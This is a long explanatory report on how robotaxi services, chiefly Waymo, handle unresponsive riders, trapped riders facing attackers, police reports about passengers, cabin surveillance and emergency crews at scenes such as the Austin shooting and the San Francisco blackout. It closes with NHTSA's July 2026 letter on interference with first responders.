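A cabin camera may not show whether a rider who stays in the car after the trip ends is asleep or dying. In 2025, Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on his way home from a birthday party in Los Angeles. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) reports that his six-minute trip had ended nearly an hour before firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right.

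### From the end of the trip to the emergency call

When the car reaches the destination, it automatically turns on the cabin lights and shows notices about the trip on the screen. If the rider does not get out, an agent talks to them through the cabin speakers and looks through the cameras. Kasendar's agent tried several times to wake him before calling 911.

Waymo's January 2026 safety plan covers riders' medical events in two sentences. They set no limit on how long an agent may keep trying to wake someone, and they give no criteria for deciding when a rider who won't wake is having "an apparent medical event" that calls for help.

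The dispatcher needs to know whether the rider is breathing. If the agent can't tell, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a potential heart attack, Roger Patterson, a commander with Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services, told TTNews. The precaution is sensible, but a sleeper's chest moves very little, and a coat or a slumped posture can hide the movement completely. A poor camera view can therefore lead dispatchers to give top priority to a call about a sleeping rider.

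### What the figures count

Austin's crews call riders who do not respond "sleepers". Most of the publicly available numbers come from Patterson, one of four officials due to brief council members on driverless vehicles at the City of Austin's *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026).

| Figure | Who supplied it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 99 sleeper calls in Austin in Waymo's first nine months there | Patterson | Riders who woke before anyone called 911 |
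| About 3% of calls ended with a trip to hospital | Patterson | People whom crews treated in the car |
| 250 incidents in San Francisco in 2025 | Austin officials, at a public meeting | How the incidents ended |

San Francisco officials did not give Bloomberg a number despite repeated requests, so the figure of 250 is second-hand. Robotaxi companies publish nothing on sleeping riders or on emergencies during trips. Waymo could probably produce the numbers easily, because every contact with rider support creates a case record that staff sort by type of problem. The most useful number would be how many sleeping riders its agents wake without calling anyone.

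Austin's rate per trip is also uncertain. *Autonomous Vehicle Update*, a city presentation (Bray, 2025), put Waymo's fleet there at more than 100 cars in August 2025. If 100 cars each made 125 trips a week, the current average for Waymo's whole fleet, Austin had about one call about a sleeping rider for every 5,000 trips. At that rate, half a million trips a week nationwide would produce 100 calls a week. The real number is probably lower, because Waymo ran a much larger service in San Francisco than in Austin, yet San Francisco's 250 calls in a year were less than twice Austin's pace.

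### When a call is worth making

Let p be the chance that an unresponsive rider has a real emergency, B the benefit of sending help to someone who does, and C the cost of a response. Calling is worthwhile when

p × B > C

At p = 0.03, B must be more than about 33 times C. B can be that large relative to C because emergency help can save a life and a response usually occupies a crew for less than an hour.

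The calculation can be illustrated with invented but plausible numbers. Suppose help prevents a death in one real emergency out of 100, and preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly the value American regulators use. B is then $100,000. Suppose also that the crew's time costs $1,000 and that the crew is unavailable to anyone else for 20 minutes. If its area has one cardiac arrest a month, the chance that it happens in those 20 minutes is 1 in 2,160. If the delay cuts that patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points, it adds about $460 to the expected cost, making C roughly $1,500.

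On these numbers, the call is worth $3,000 and costs $1,500. It breaks even when p is 1.5 per cent. Patterson can therefore be right that sleeper calls use a lot of resources, even if making them is the right decision.

An agent should still try to wake the rider first, because each failed attempt makes it more likely that the rider is seriously ill. Suppose one in 1,000 riders who stay in their seats is seriously ill, and two minutes of loud calls wake 97 per cent of the rest. Of every 1,000 such riders, one ill rider and about 30 sleepers would remain unresponsive, so the probability of serious illness would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 3 per cent.

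Waiting much longer does more harm than good. If a third minute of calls would wake only three of the remaining 30 sleepers, it would save three responses, worth $4,500. But if each minute of delay takes away a tenth of the benefit of helping the ill rider, that minute would also lose $10,000 of that benefit. An hour is far too long, because someone whose heart has stopped can suffer brain damage within about five minutes. If Kasendar had been in cardiac arrest, the firefighters would almost certainly have come too late.

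### Why the transport rate is a poor estimate of p

If Patterson's 3 per cent refers to the 99 calls, it represents about three people. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.6 per cent, which extends from below the break-even value of 1.5 per cent to far above it.

The transport rate is also an imperfect measure of how many riders had a real emergency. Paramedics can reverse an opioid overdose or treat low blood sugar on the spot, and the patient may then refuse to go to hospital. The rate does not count these patients, though the call may have saved their lives. It does count very drunk riders whom crews may take to hospital as a precaution, even if they would have been fine after a night's sleep.

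The rate is also an average over calls in which agents had very different information. A rider who is snoring and shifts in his seat has a much lower p than one who has not visibly moved for ten minutes. The citywide average is therefore only a starting point for an agent deciding about a particular rider.

### Checking for breath, or sending a member of staff

The radar that could find a stowaway by his breathing could also check a sleeper once the car has stopped.

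A breathing check cannot rule out an emergency, because people who have had a stroke or a drug overdose may still be breathing. Suppose 30 of 1,000 unresponsive riders have an emergency, and 10 of them have stopped or nearly stopped breathing while the other 20 breathe normally. The radar confirms normal breathing in 95 per cent of the people who have it and never reports it in anyone else.

| Result of check | Riders | Real emergencies | B must exceed |
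|---|---|---|---|
| No check made | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 33 × C |
| Breathing confirmed | About 940 | 19 (2%) | 50 × C |
| Breathing not confirmed | About 60 | 11 (18%) | 5 × C |

The check identifies a small group of people who need an ambulance immediately. For the rest, the risk falls only from 3 to 2 per cent. The main benefit for them is that the dispatcher no longer has to assume a heart attack and might send a smaller crew.

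For riders who are breathing, the company could also send one of its own staff to open the door and shake them. A staff visit costs s. If the rider proves to be ill, the company must call 911 anyway, and the rider loses some benefit L because help arrives later. Sending staff first is better when

s + p(C + L) < C

If C is $1,500 and a visit costs $100, staff should visit a rider who is breathing normally before anyone calls 911, unless the delay would lose more than about two-thirds of the $100,000 benefit of help. If the radar can't confirm that the rider is breathing, the limit is 6 per cent, so the agent should call 911 at once.

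Waymo already has roadside crews, and at Austin's rate they would have had one sleeping rider to attend to every two or three days. The difficulty is reaching riders quickly late at night. If the rider is breathing, the car could shorten the wait by driving towards the crew, although a person who wakes up in an unfamiliar depot may be alarmed. Gig workers, whom operators already pay to close doors, would be a bad substitute for the crews because a stranger without medical training should not climb in beside an unconscious passenger.

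### Riders who really are in trouble

In December 2025, a woman on her way to hospital in San Francisco gave birth in the back of a Waymo. TTNews, citing NBC News, reported that the vehicle detected "unusual activity" and that a remote agent called to check on her and then contacted 911. It was at least the second birth in a Waymo, after one in Phoenix.

The system handles emergencies like labour best, because the woman moves, makes noise and can answer an agent's questions. "Unusual activity" could cover anything from an unfastened belt to a passenger lying across the seat. If the rider is already heading to a hospital, driving on may also be quicker than stopping to wait for an ambulance.

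A rider who quietly loses consciousness is much harder to notice. He stays in his seat with his belt fastened, as a normal rider would, and may attract no attention until he fails to get out. If he collapses at a random moment in a 20-minute trip, ten minutes will pass on average before the car arrives. A taxi driver might also fail to notice, but might hear him slump or stop talking.

Cruise seems to have checked on some riders during the trip. Popular Science's *San Francisco is pushing back against the rise of robotaxis* describes three 911 dispatches, from December 2022 on, to Cruise passengers who had not answered the car's voice link. Crews found them asleep on the way to their destinations. Calling riders mid-trip could save someone who has collapsed, but it also disturbs people who have good reason to nap. A breathing sensor could check riders silently when the car stops at a red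 light, and an agent would need to speak only if the reading looked wrong.

Riders who can still use their hands have several ways to get help. A Waymo passenger can dial 911 or contact rider support, which typically answers calls within 60 seconds. Companions can use the button on the car's screen even if the account isn't theirs. Zoox has emergency buttons above the seats, on the screen and in its app, but they connect to a support representative, who contacts first responders if necessary.

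Reaching 911 through an agent adds a step, so if someone has stopped breathing, a companion who can speak should call 911 directly and start chest compressions. An agent is more useful to a rider who is alone and can press a button but can't explain where the car is.

### Who should bear the cost

Patterson told Austin's council members in April that most sleepers need no further treatment, and that his service does not want to commit large crews to them while other patients may be waiting. He does not argue that companies should ignore unresponsive riders. San Francisco's transport agencies and its disability office had already argued, in response to Cruise's three sleepers, that using public crews for non-emergencies leaves fewer for people in real need.

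Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in automated driving, argues that a company loses much of its reason to solve a problem when somebody else takes responsibility for it. He says local governments are "massively subsidizing" the development and operation of driverless cars.

The word "massively" is hard to justify from sleeper calls alone. If each call takes $1,000 of crew time, Austin's 99 calls cost $99,000, or about 20 cents a trip on the rough estimate above. But Smith was talking about more than sleepers, and his point about incentives holds even when the sums are small. A 911 call gets Waymo a medical check and an empty car ready for its next customer, while a breathing sensor or a staff visit would cost the company money without saving it any.

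Waymo's response is mostly about the quality of care, as in David Margines's comparison with taxi drivers. A spokesperson told TTNews that the company has "robust systems and trained professionals" to support riders. Kasendar partly agrees, and said the episode made him more likely to use Waymo. He paid only his original $8 fare and was not charged for the fire service's visit. But his satisfaction does not address Patterson's concern about patients elsewhere in the city.

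Waymo did not answer him in person either, as it sent nobody to the April meeting, according to the Austin Chronicle. The company said in a statement afterwards that it had already answered officials' questions about its response to a mass shooting in March, which was the meeting's main concern.

A fairer comparison would also count the 911 calls that robotaxis prevent. Some of these riders might otherwise have driven home drunk or fallen asleep on a pavement, and either could have led to a call. Preventing even one serious drunk-driving crash would outweigh many calls about sleeping riders, but nobody has published an estimate of how many calls robotaxis prevent.

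### Fines for blocking crews, but not for sleepers

Since the summer of 2026, new rules and proposals have focused on vehicles that obstruct emergency crews. California will penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). A San Francisco supervisor wants fines for interfering with emergency operations (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*), and a proposal for federal standards has a similar aim (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). In September, San Diego's council called for more safeguards after similar incidents (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*).

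A properly parked car with a sleeping rider inside blocks nobody, so a fine for obstruction would not normally apply. As of early December, no American city or state appears to have announced a fee for calls about sleeping riders, and no company appears to have published a new procedure for making those calls.

Austin probably could not charge such a fee on its own, because Texas law prohibits cities from regulating driverless vehicles. The city's requests in April concerned emergency zones, disaster planning and traffic tickets, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*, which mentions no such fee. Texas does require companies to have emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Bray writes that these plans must explain, among other things, how to reach the company's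 staff and how to tow the car. The state could also require them to specify how long staff may try to wake a rider and what staff must check before calling 911.

Many American cities bill property owners for repeated false burglar alarms, which is a precedent for charging fleet operators for calls. If Austin had charged $1,000 a call, Waymo would have paid a little under $1,000 per car over nine months, which might be enough to make breathing sensors worth installing.

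Charging the company a fee for every emergency call would be dangerous, because an agent under pressure to save money might wait another ten minutes hoping the rider wakes. A safer version would exempt calls where the rider turned out to be ill or the agent could not confirm breathing, and would give agents no more than a few minutes to decide. The company would then pay mainly for sending public crews to riders it already knew were breathing, whom its own staff could most safely visit first.

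## People who block, threaten or misuse the vehicle, and when police are called

When an attacker is outside a robotaxi, the rider can't safely get out and needs the car to drive away, but anyone can prevent that by standing in front of it.

Human drivers also stop for people, but someone who blocks one cannot be sure the driver will stay patient, and that doubt deters most people. There is much less doubt with a robotaxi, because its makers program it not to drive at people. Better sensors would not prevent the blocking, because the car has already detected the person correctly.

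### Ways out for a trapped rider

Suppose a man steps in front of a robotaxi at a red light and starts shouting at the woman inside. When the light turns green, the car stays where it is.

The simplest option is to wait behind locked doors until the man outside loses interest. That usually works if he only wants attention, but if he wants to get in, he may eventually break a window, so waiting becomes more dangerous the longer he keeps trying.

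The car can reverse only if the road behind it is empty, and at a traffic light it often isn't. Reversing also works badly if the person follows the car. Suppose the car needs a gap of 6 metres to steer around him. If he walks after it at 1.4 m/s while it reverses at 5 mph, it has to back up for about seven seconds and 16 metres to open that gap, and if he jogs, he can keep up with it.

Remote staff can also help the ADS find another route or make a multi-point turn. Both need free space beside the car, and someone on foot can block that space by stepping sideways faster than the car can turn.

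Waymo's January 2026 safety plan describes a prompt, on the car's screen or in the app, that lets riders report an urgent need for help or honk the horn. Honking may bring witnesses, but it may also anger the man or attract people who take his side.

Staff can play recorded messages to people outside the vehicle. The request for more space suits a pedestrian who has not noticed that he is in the way. An attacker who hears the message that begins "I can't move at the moment but help is on the way" learns that his blockade is working. The warning that the authorities are coming is much better, because it gives him a reason to leave. It would probably be better still for staff to speak to him live, describe his clothes and tell him the cameras are recording, but the plan mentions live speech only with riders and first responders.

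An agent should call the police at the first sign of violence, because doing so does not rule out any of the other options. But the attack may end before officers arrive.

### Four riders who could not leave

| Rider | Duration | What the car did | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina Green, San Francisco, 2024 | A few minutes | Stayed in the junction | Asked if she was all right and wanted police |
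| Anders Sorman-Nilsson, Los Angeles, 2025 | About 5 minutes | Stopped, surrounded by five men on e-bikes | Not reported |
| Doug Fulop, San Francisco, January 2026 | About 6 minutes | Drove off once the attacker stepped away | Stayed on the phone but would not move the car |
| Sherman Watson, San Francisco, May 2026 | About 10 minutes | Did not move | Did not move the car |

Green, whom early reports called Amina V., was in the front passenger seat when two men blocked her car and demanded her phone number, according to KQED. The screen displayed a message that help would come shortly. Accounts differ on when help came. The San Francisco Chronicle reported that she managed to press the support button only after the men had left, but she told PCMag that Waymo phoned her during the incident. Both reports are in the AI Incident Database.

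Fulop's case was much more violent. A man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill Fulop and two other passengers for giving money to a robot, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). The passengers called 911 and Waymo. Waymo's agent said the company would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked. Bystanders began cheering the attacker on, which distracted him enough that he moved away and the car could leave. Police arrived shortly afterwards.

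A Waymo spokesperson called the attack a "rare occurrence". Fulop stopped using the service for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy. Waymo apparently had not changed it by 9 May, when two vandals attacked Watson's car at a traffic light (AI Incident Database, *‘They’re going to kill me’*, 2026). *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) recounts that Watson could not get customer service to move the car while the vandals shattered the windshield in front of him. He could not honk the horn either, although Waymo had described that feature to its regulator more than three months earlier. Under the plan, riders "may be prompted" to use the horn, so perhaps the button does not always appear, but it should be on the screen throughout every trip.

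Waymo has a serious reason for keeping the car still, because someone pressed against the bodywork can slip under a wheel and the sensors cover that area poorly. But an attacker on his feet can step back, unlike a pedestrian lying on the road. If an agent can see that the road ahead is clear and everyone nearby is standing to the side, driving away slowly may injure the attacker's foot, but staying may let him reach people he has threatened to kill. Most taxi drivers would leave, and Waymo's event response staff should be able to authorise the ADS to do the same.

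Such an exception would depend on an agent correctly judging a chaotic scene at night, and agents make mistakes. It also wouldn't help a rider whose attacker stays in front of the car.

Not every trapped rider wanted a driver. Sorman-Nilsson felt safe behind locked doors while the men banged on the windows and demanded he open up. He thought a driver might have panicked and made things worse, or made him hand over his wallet. Green said she had felt like "a sitting duck", but still considered Waymo safer than ride-hailing services, whose drivers had made her uncomfortable. Both met people who gave up without breaking anything, so their experience is weak evidence about attacks like Watson's.

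### Covered sensors, stamped windshields and traffic cones

A stranger can also immobilise a car by covering its outside sensors, for example with a coat. Waymo's rule that the car must then stop and wait is sensible, since a car shouldn't move when it can't detect its surroundings, but people can exploit it.

Robert Moreno and his husband were in a Waymo in San Francisco in February 2024 when a man tried to cover its sensors. Moreno said in ABC7 News' *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* that they did not know whether it was safe to get out into the rain and the dark. Waymo's written rules on tampering would not have helped them decide. The penalties in those rules, such as losing an account, apply to riders who tamper, not to strangers on the street.

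Immobilising a car helps against thieves, who need it to move, but not against vandals. It stopped a man who tried to drive off in a Waymo in Los Angeles in January 2025.

Crowds can block several cars at once. In San Francisco's Marina District in 2025, men climbed onto a Waymo while others cheered, and at one point three Waymos were stalled (Wang, 2025, *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California*). Waymo can keep its cars away from scheduled events such as parades, but it cannot plan around a crowd that forms outside bars at two in the morning.

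A man in Denver has repeatedly blocked Waymos. He parks his Toyota in front of one, puts orange cones around it and throws eggs. The cars treat the cones as marking areas they must not enter (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). Waymo counted at least 30 attacks and reported seven to police, according to the press report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). It had to take the cars out of service for cleaning, which cost about $2,000. A remote agent who sees the man unloading cones from his trunk could tell the ADS to disregard them, but the Toyota would still block the car.

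If a car cannot escape, the main protection against repeat attacks is the prospect of punishment, but prosecutors have been inconsistent. The San Francisco District Attorney charged a man over several attacks on Waymos in 2025, including one in which he allegedly caved in the windshield by jumping on it while a passenger was aboard. Police recorded the attack on Watson's car only as "malicious mischief". Denver's prosecutors declined to charge a man with throwing eggs at Waymos because the eggs had caused no damage, and on 3 December 2026 it was still unclear whether police could charge him with anything, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

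Damage to the car is an incomplete measure of how serious these attacks are, because it leaves out the harm to the people inside. An attack that prevents a rider from leaving for ten minutes is serious even if the car is only dirtied.

### The San Mateo teenagers

Staff sometimes report riders to the police. On 6 July 2026, Waymo called the police in San Mateo, California, about two apparently drunk 15-year-old riders with a toy gun.

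In Fox LA's *Teens detained in California after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns in Waymo* (2026), police spokesperson Jeanine Luna said the company reported that staff had seen what they took for a black firearm. The boys were raising and lowering it, passing it to each other and hiding it from passers-by, and it seemed to recoil.

Nobody has explained what made staff look. Neuman reports that, according to police, Waymo's systems detected behaviour that triggered a safety response. Ding (2026) notes in *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* that Waymo did not answer the Associated Press's questions about it. Software might have recognised a gun. More ordinary explanations are that someone on the street complained, since a bystander's photographs show the boys hanging out of the windows, or that an unfastened seat belt prompted a routine check.

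Waymo stopped the car in a shopping centre parking lot and told the boys that it was having trouble. Police told InsideEVs that this was a "ruse" to give officers time to get into position. Five officers, one with a dog, surrounded the car, according to *Driverless Waymo Car Calls Calif. Police on Teens Accused of Drinking*. A police video described in 404 Media's *Cops Say Waymo Snitched on Teens* shows several officers approaching with guns drawn. They found an open container of alcohol and a toy that fires soft water beads. Nobody was hurt, and police released the boys to their parents while prosecutors considered charges.

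### The risks of an armed response

Luna called the stop "wholly appropriate", and it's hard to disagree, since officers had received a report of someone firing a gun from a moving vehicle. Luna also said that young people paint toy guns black to make them look real, and that beads fired from a moving car can be dangerous. Waymo would have been right to stop the car even if its staff had recognised the toy.

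The danger is that officers know little when they arrive. In 2014, a police officer in Cleveland shot and killed Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with a toy gun. The 911 caller had said the gun was probably fake, but the dispatcher did not pass that on. Remote agents should therefore report their doubts as clearly as their suspicions, including how old the riders look and whether anyone seems hurt. Hearing the cabin could also help. A real gunshot inside a car is far louder than a bead gun, so an agent with audio would have had good reason to suspect a toy.

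The ruse had advantages, because if the boys had been carrying a real gun, a warning might have led them to run into a busy shopping centre with it. But riders who think their car has broken down do not expect armed police, and one of the boys might have climbed out to look while holding the toy. Luna said in the department's defence that the boys could have left before officers arrived and chose not to, but the ruse weakens that point because they believed the car had a fault.

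A safer procedure would end the ruse once officers were in place. An agent could then tell the riders over the speakers that police were outside and tell them to put everything down and show their hands. Waymo's representative spoke to the officers through the car during the stop, so the equipment already exists. Staff should also stop the car somewhere less busy than a shopping centre when they can.

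The two young riders Waymo reported to the police in San Francisco that September had a real gun, a home-made, untraceable rifle (Landymore, 2026, *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle*). An agent who assumed, based on the San Mateo case, that teenagers carry toys would have made a serious mistake.

### When staff should call the police

Waymo's plan sets different thresholds for riders who may be committing a crime and riders who may be victims of one.

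| Situation | What the plan tells staff to do |
|---|---|
| A rider's behaviour is "potentially criminal" | End the trip, let the car pull over and call 911 |
| Someone outside threatens the car or its riders | Request police or medical help "as may be needed" |
| A rider interferes with the outside sensors | Possibly end the trip and report the rider to police |

The first rule also covers a rider who harasses or assaults a companion. Pulling over gives the victim a way out, and calling 911 without asking permission makes sense when the attacker is beside them and can hear. Afterwards, Waymo considers closing the offender's account, though this does little if the offender was a guest on someone else's account.

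But "potentially criminal" covers far more than assault. Taken literally, the wording requires agents to call 911 about a 20-year-old with a can of beer. If agents noticed under-age drinking or illegal drugs on one trip in 1,000, a service with half a million weekly trips would make 500 such calls a week, many of them about people who endangered nobody. Agents presumably use more discretion than the wording allows, but riders cannot know how much.

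The rule for threats from outside leaves too much to judgement. Green's agent asked if she wanted the police, which was reasonable when two men were blocking the road and pestering her, but a rider should not have to ask for the police when someone is breaking the windshield.

Immediate danger to a person would be a better test for both situations. A gun, an assault or an attempt to break into an occupied car would justify calling 911 at once. If a rider is drinking under age, an agent could speak to them first and, if the rider is a minor, arrange for an adult to meet the car.

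No threshold will catch offences that look like ordinary trips. According to Ding, a burglar stole activewear from a San Francisco yoga studio in June 2026 and escaped in a Waymo. A cabin camera would not show that the clothes he was carrying were stolen.

### Who can watch the cabin, and who gets the video

After the San Mateo stop, the police department posted on Facebook that Waymo knew where people's teenagers were. Some people who replied objected to the surveillance.

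Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told Neuman that being alone in a car makes people think they are in private. The cameras are also easy to overlook. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, doubts that riders give informed consent, because most probably never learn everything the company does with the data. He accepts that carriers may have a duty to report danger, but worries that they could use this duty as a pretext to collect identifiable data indiscriminately for unspecified purposes.

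Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the University of Toronto, is more sympathetic to Waymo. He compares the cameras to a taxi driver's glance in the mirror and notes that many Uber cars record the back seat too. The mirror comparison justifies watching for trouble better than keeping the recording, because a driver's memory fades and police cannot request a copy of it.

Waymo did not reply to Neuman. It declined to comment to Fox LA but sent its policies, which allow live viewing in urgent cases. They also allow the company to share data with police to meet legal requirements or to protect "the safety of you and others". The safety provision is broad enough to let Waymo volunteer information without a warrant, as it did in San Mateo when it told police what staff had seen. Police then asked for the cabin footage as evidence.

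The public does not know how often staff watch live video, how long Waymo keeps cabin video or how many police requests it receives. Its safety plan sets no date for deleting camera recordings. Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user data in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some data in more than 80 per cent of cases, according to its transparency report. Those figures cover all of Google's services as well as Waymo, so they don't show how many requests involved robotaxis or how often Waymo disclosed data. Police have used footage from the outside cameras, for example in a hit-and-run investigation in Los Angeles in 2025.

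Acquisti thinks developers could build in privacy protections instead of assuming they have to monitor people. A car could analyse the video on board, send pictures to staff only when the software detects a weapon or a fight, and erase everything else soon after the trip. Fewer staff would see riders, but software would monitor every rider constantly, and every false alarm would still send pictures of riders to staff. That seems a good trade-off if Waymo publishes what triggers an alert and how often the alerts are wrong.

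Watson, by contrast, wanted Waymo's recording of the attack. According to Barmann, the company refused to release it, saying that he had no proper legal justification for the request. Police could not seek a warrant for it either unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. A rider caught in such an attack should be able to make the company preserve the footage and give it to investigators, whether or not the company wants to press charges.

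## Emergency crews and driverless vehicles at the scene

Police officers, firefighters and paramedics can ask the driver of an ordinary car to switch off the engine, unlock the doors or move out of the way. With a robotaxi, they have to do these things themselves or find someone at the company who can.

### From identifying the car to moving it

Companies publish guides for emergency crews, and Waymo has one for each of its two vehicle models. Its *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024) covers the Jaguar and includes the carmaker's instructions for rescuers. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* lists what these guides must cover, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same list to commercial services.

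| Task for the crew | What the company must provide |
|---|---|
| Identify the car and its operator | Pictures of the vehicle, the company's address, and a way to show the owner's or operator's details |
| Make sure it will not move | Instructions for telling whether the ADS is on, switching it off and confirming that it is off |
| Reach a company agent | A dedicated phone number and a voice link in the car |
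| Get people out | A way to tell whether anyone is aboard, and advice on where to cut the bodywork |
| Deal with power and fire | Instructions for disconnecting the electrical power and putting out a fire |
| Clear the road | Instructions for driving the car away or towing it |

Keeping the car still is the most urgent task when someone is underneath it or a crew has to work in front of it. An electric car is silent when stationary, so the crew can't tell by listening whether it is on. California requires a light that shows when the automated driving system is on, but the light is inside the cabin, where someone approaching the bumper may not see it. It is safer to have the company's remote staff immobilise the car, which California requires them to be able to do. During a traffic stop, those staff may not move the car unless an officer tells them to. If nobody at the company answers, firefighters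 can chock the wheels.

The biggest practical difference between operators is whether their cars have a steering wheel. A police officer can drive a Waymo Jaguar away once the automated driving system is off. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so a crew needs remote staff to guide it or a truck to tow it. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car out of the way themselves.

Waymo has trained more than 35,000 first responders from over 150 agencies in person. It has also produced an online course with the GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices. Crews need training in advance because they have no time to read a guide if they first encounter a robotaxi at a fire.

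### Three minutes in Austin

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo on its way to pick up a rider blocked an ambulance near a mass shooting on West Sixth Street in Austin. It had stopped sideways across the road while attempting a U-turn. Waymo designs its cars to turn away from emergency scenes, so the car may have been behaving as designed, but a car halfway through a U-turn can block the whole street.

Axios reconstructed what happened next from a bystander's video. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the recording and scanned a QR code on the side of the car to contact Waymo. He got in about 30 seconds later, then took nearly a minute to switch off the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. According to Waymo, the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

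An ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin looked for another route after a Waymo robotaxi blocked it. A spokesperson for the local ambulance service said the car had "briefly" interfered with access but had not significantly affected patient care, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports called the incident "an unacceptable operational failure" and said that cars unable to handle sirens and flashing lights should come off the road.

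The ambulance service and Lohr can both be right, because the service was judging the outcome and Lohr was judging the car's performance. The outcome depended on an officer arriving quickly and on Waymo answering him. Koopman told Axios that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation", the kind of situation machine learning handles worst. A human driver in the same spot might have mounted the kerb as soon as the siren sounded.

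### Fifty-three minutes on hold in San Francisco

Ten weeks earlier, on 20 December 2025, Waymo had often failed to answer when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. That is about half of Waymo's nationwide fleet two months later, so the figure may count some cars more than once.

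People had to retrieve Waymos by hand at least 63 times, and first responders did so in at least two of those cases. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing on 2 March that her staff had called Waymo's first-responder line 31 times. One caller was on hold for 53 minutes, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Carroll also said that police had helped clear Waymos from at least four junctions, Futurism reported. Officers called the company or a tow truck, or moved the cars themselves.

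Waymo's early accounts made the problem sound smaller. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company stressed that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and said that slow replies to its cars had added to congestion in some cases. In January, a representative told the state's utilities commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Even three instances are serious, because a 40-minute delay to an ambulance can cost a life.

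At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the first-responder line. That is a poor excuse, because a separate team could have answered the line.

The team would not have needed many people. If all 31 of the city's calls had come at random within a single hour and each had taken ten minutes, they would have kept about five agents busy on average. Under the standard queueing formula, about 60 per cent of callers would have waited more than 30 seconds with six agents on duty, and fewer than 4 per cent with ten. Officers in the street probably called as well, which would have raised the number of agents needed, but Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February.

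Waymo told the hearing that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and set up a system to prioritize urgent problems. It has also given its cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. The company would not tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity, but it agreed with the city that first responders were removing too many of its cars.

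A year before the blackout, Waymo (2024) announced that an independent review had confirmed the safety of its first-responder programme. Such a review can check manuals and training, but the blackout tested how many calls the company could take at once.

The commentary from Stanford CIS considers a larger disaster, in which a power cut also takes down wireless communications and robotaxis cannot receive remote assistance. The hotline, the QR code and the car's voice link could all fail too. Crews would then need a way to take control of the car without the company's help, such as a physical key. Such a key would also attract thieves, but American fire services already manage a similar risk with the master keys that open lockboxes on commercial buildings.

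### Fireworks and flat batteries

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos stalled in San Francisco in traffic after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that some drove off once the roads cleared, but crews had to tow others that ran out of charge. Austin's quick solution, having an officer drive the car away, would not have worked on the cars with flat batteries. The fleet needs to send cars home, or park them legally, while they still have enough charge to get there.

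At least two Waymos also drove over lit fireworks, and one of the cars caught fire. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but the fire added to the workload of a fire service that was handling more than 500 calls that night.

Waymo blamed severe congestion, the number of visitors and unplanned road closures. It may not have expected the closures, but it knew the date of the fireworks in advance. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state for new standards, including proof that driverless cars are ready for large crowds, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026).

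### What NHTSA asked for in July

On 8 July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, driven into active emergency scenes, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". In safety engineering, a functional insufficiency means that a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Under that label, a company can't defend itself by showing that nothing had broken.

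Morrison wrote that NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the companies' solutions. He told them to focus their resources on the issue immediately, but set no date for a working fix and no specific penalty. He also warned that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers against developers who failed to address significant safety concerns. News reports made the deadline sound stricter than it was. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, for example, said companies had to fix the problem by the end of July.

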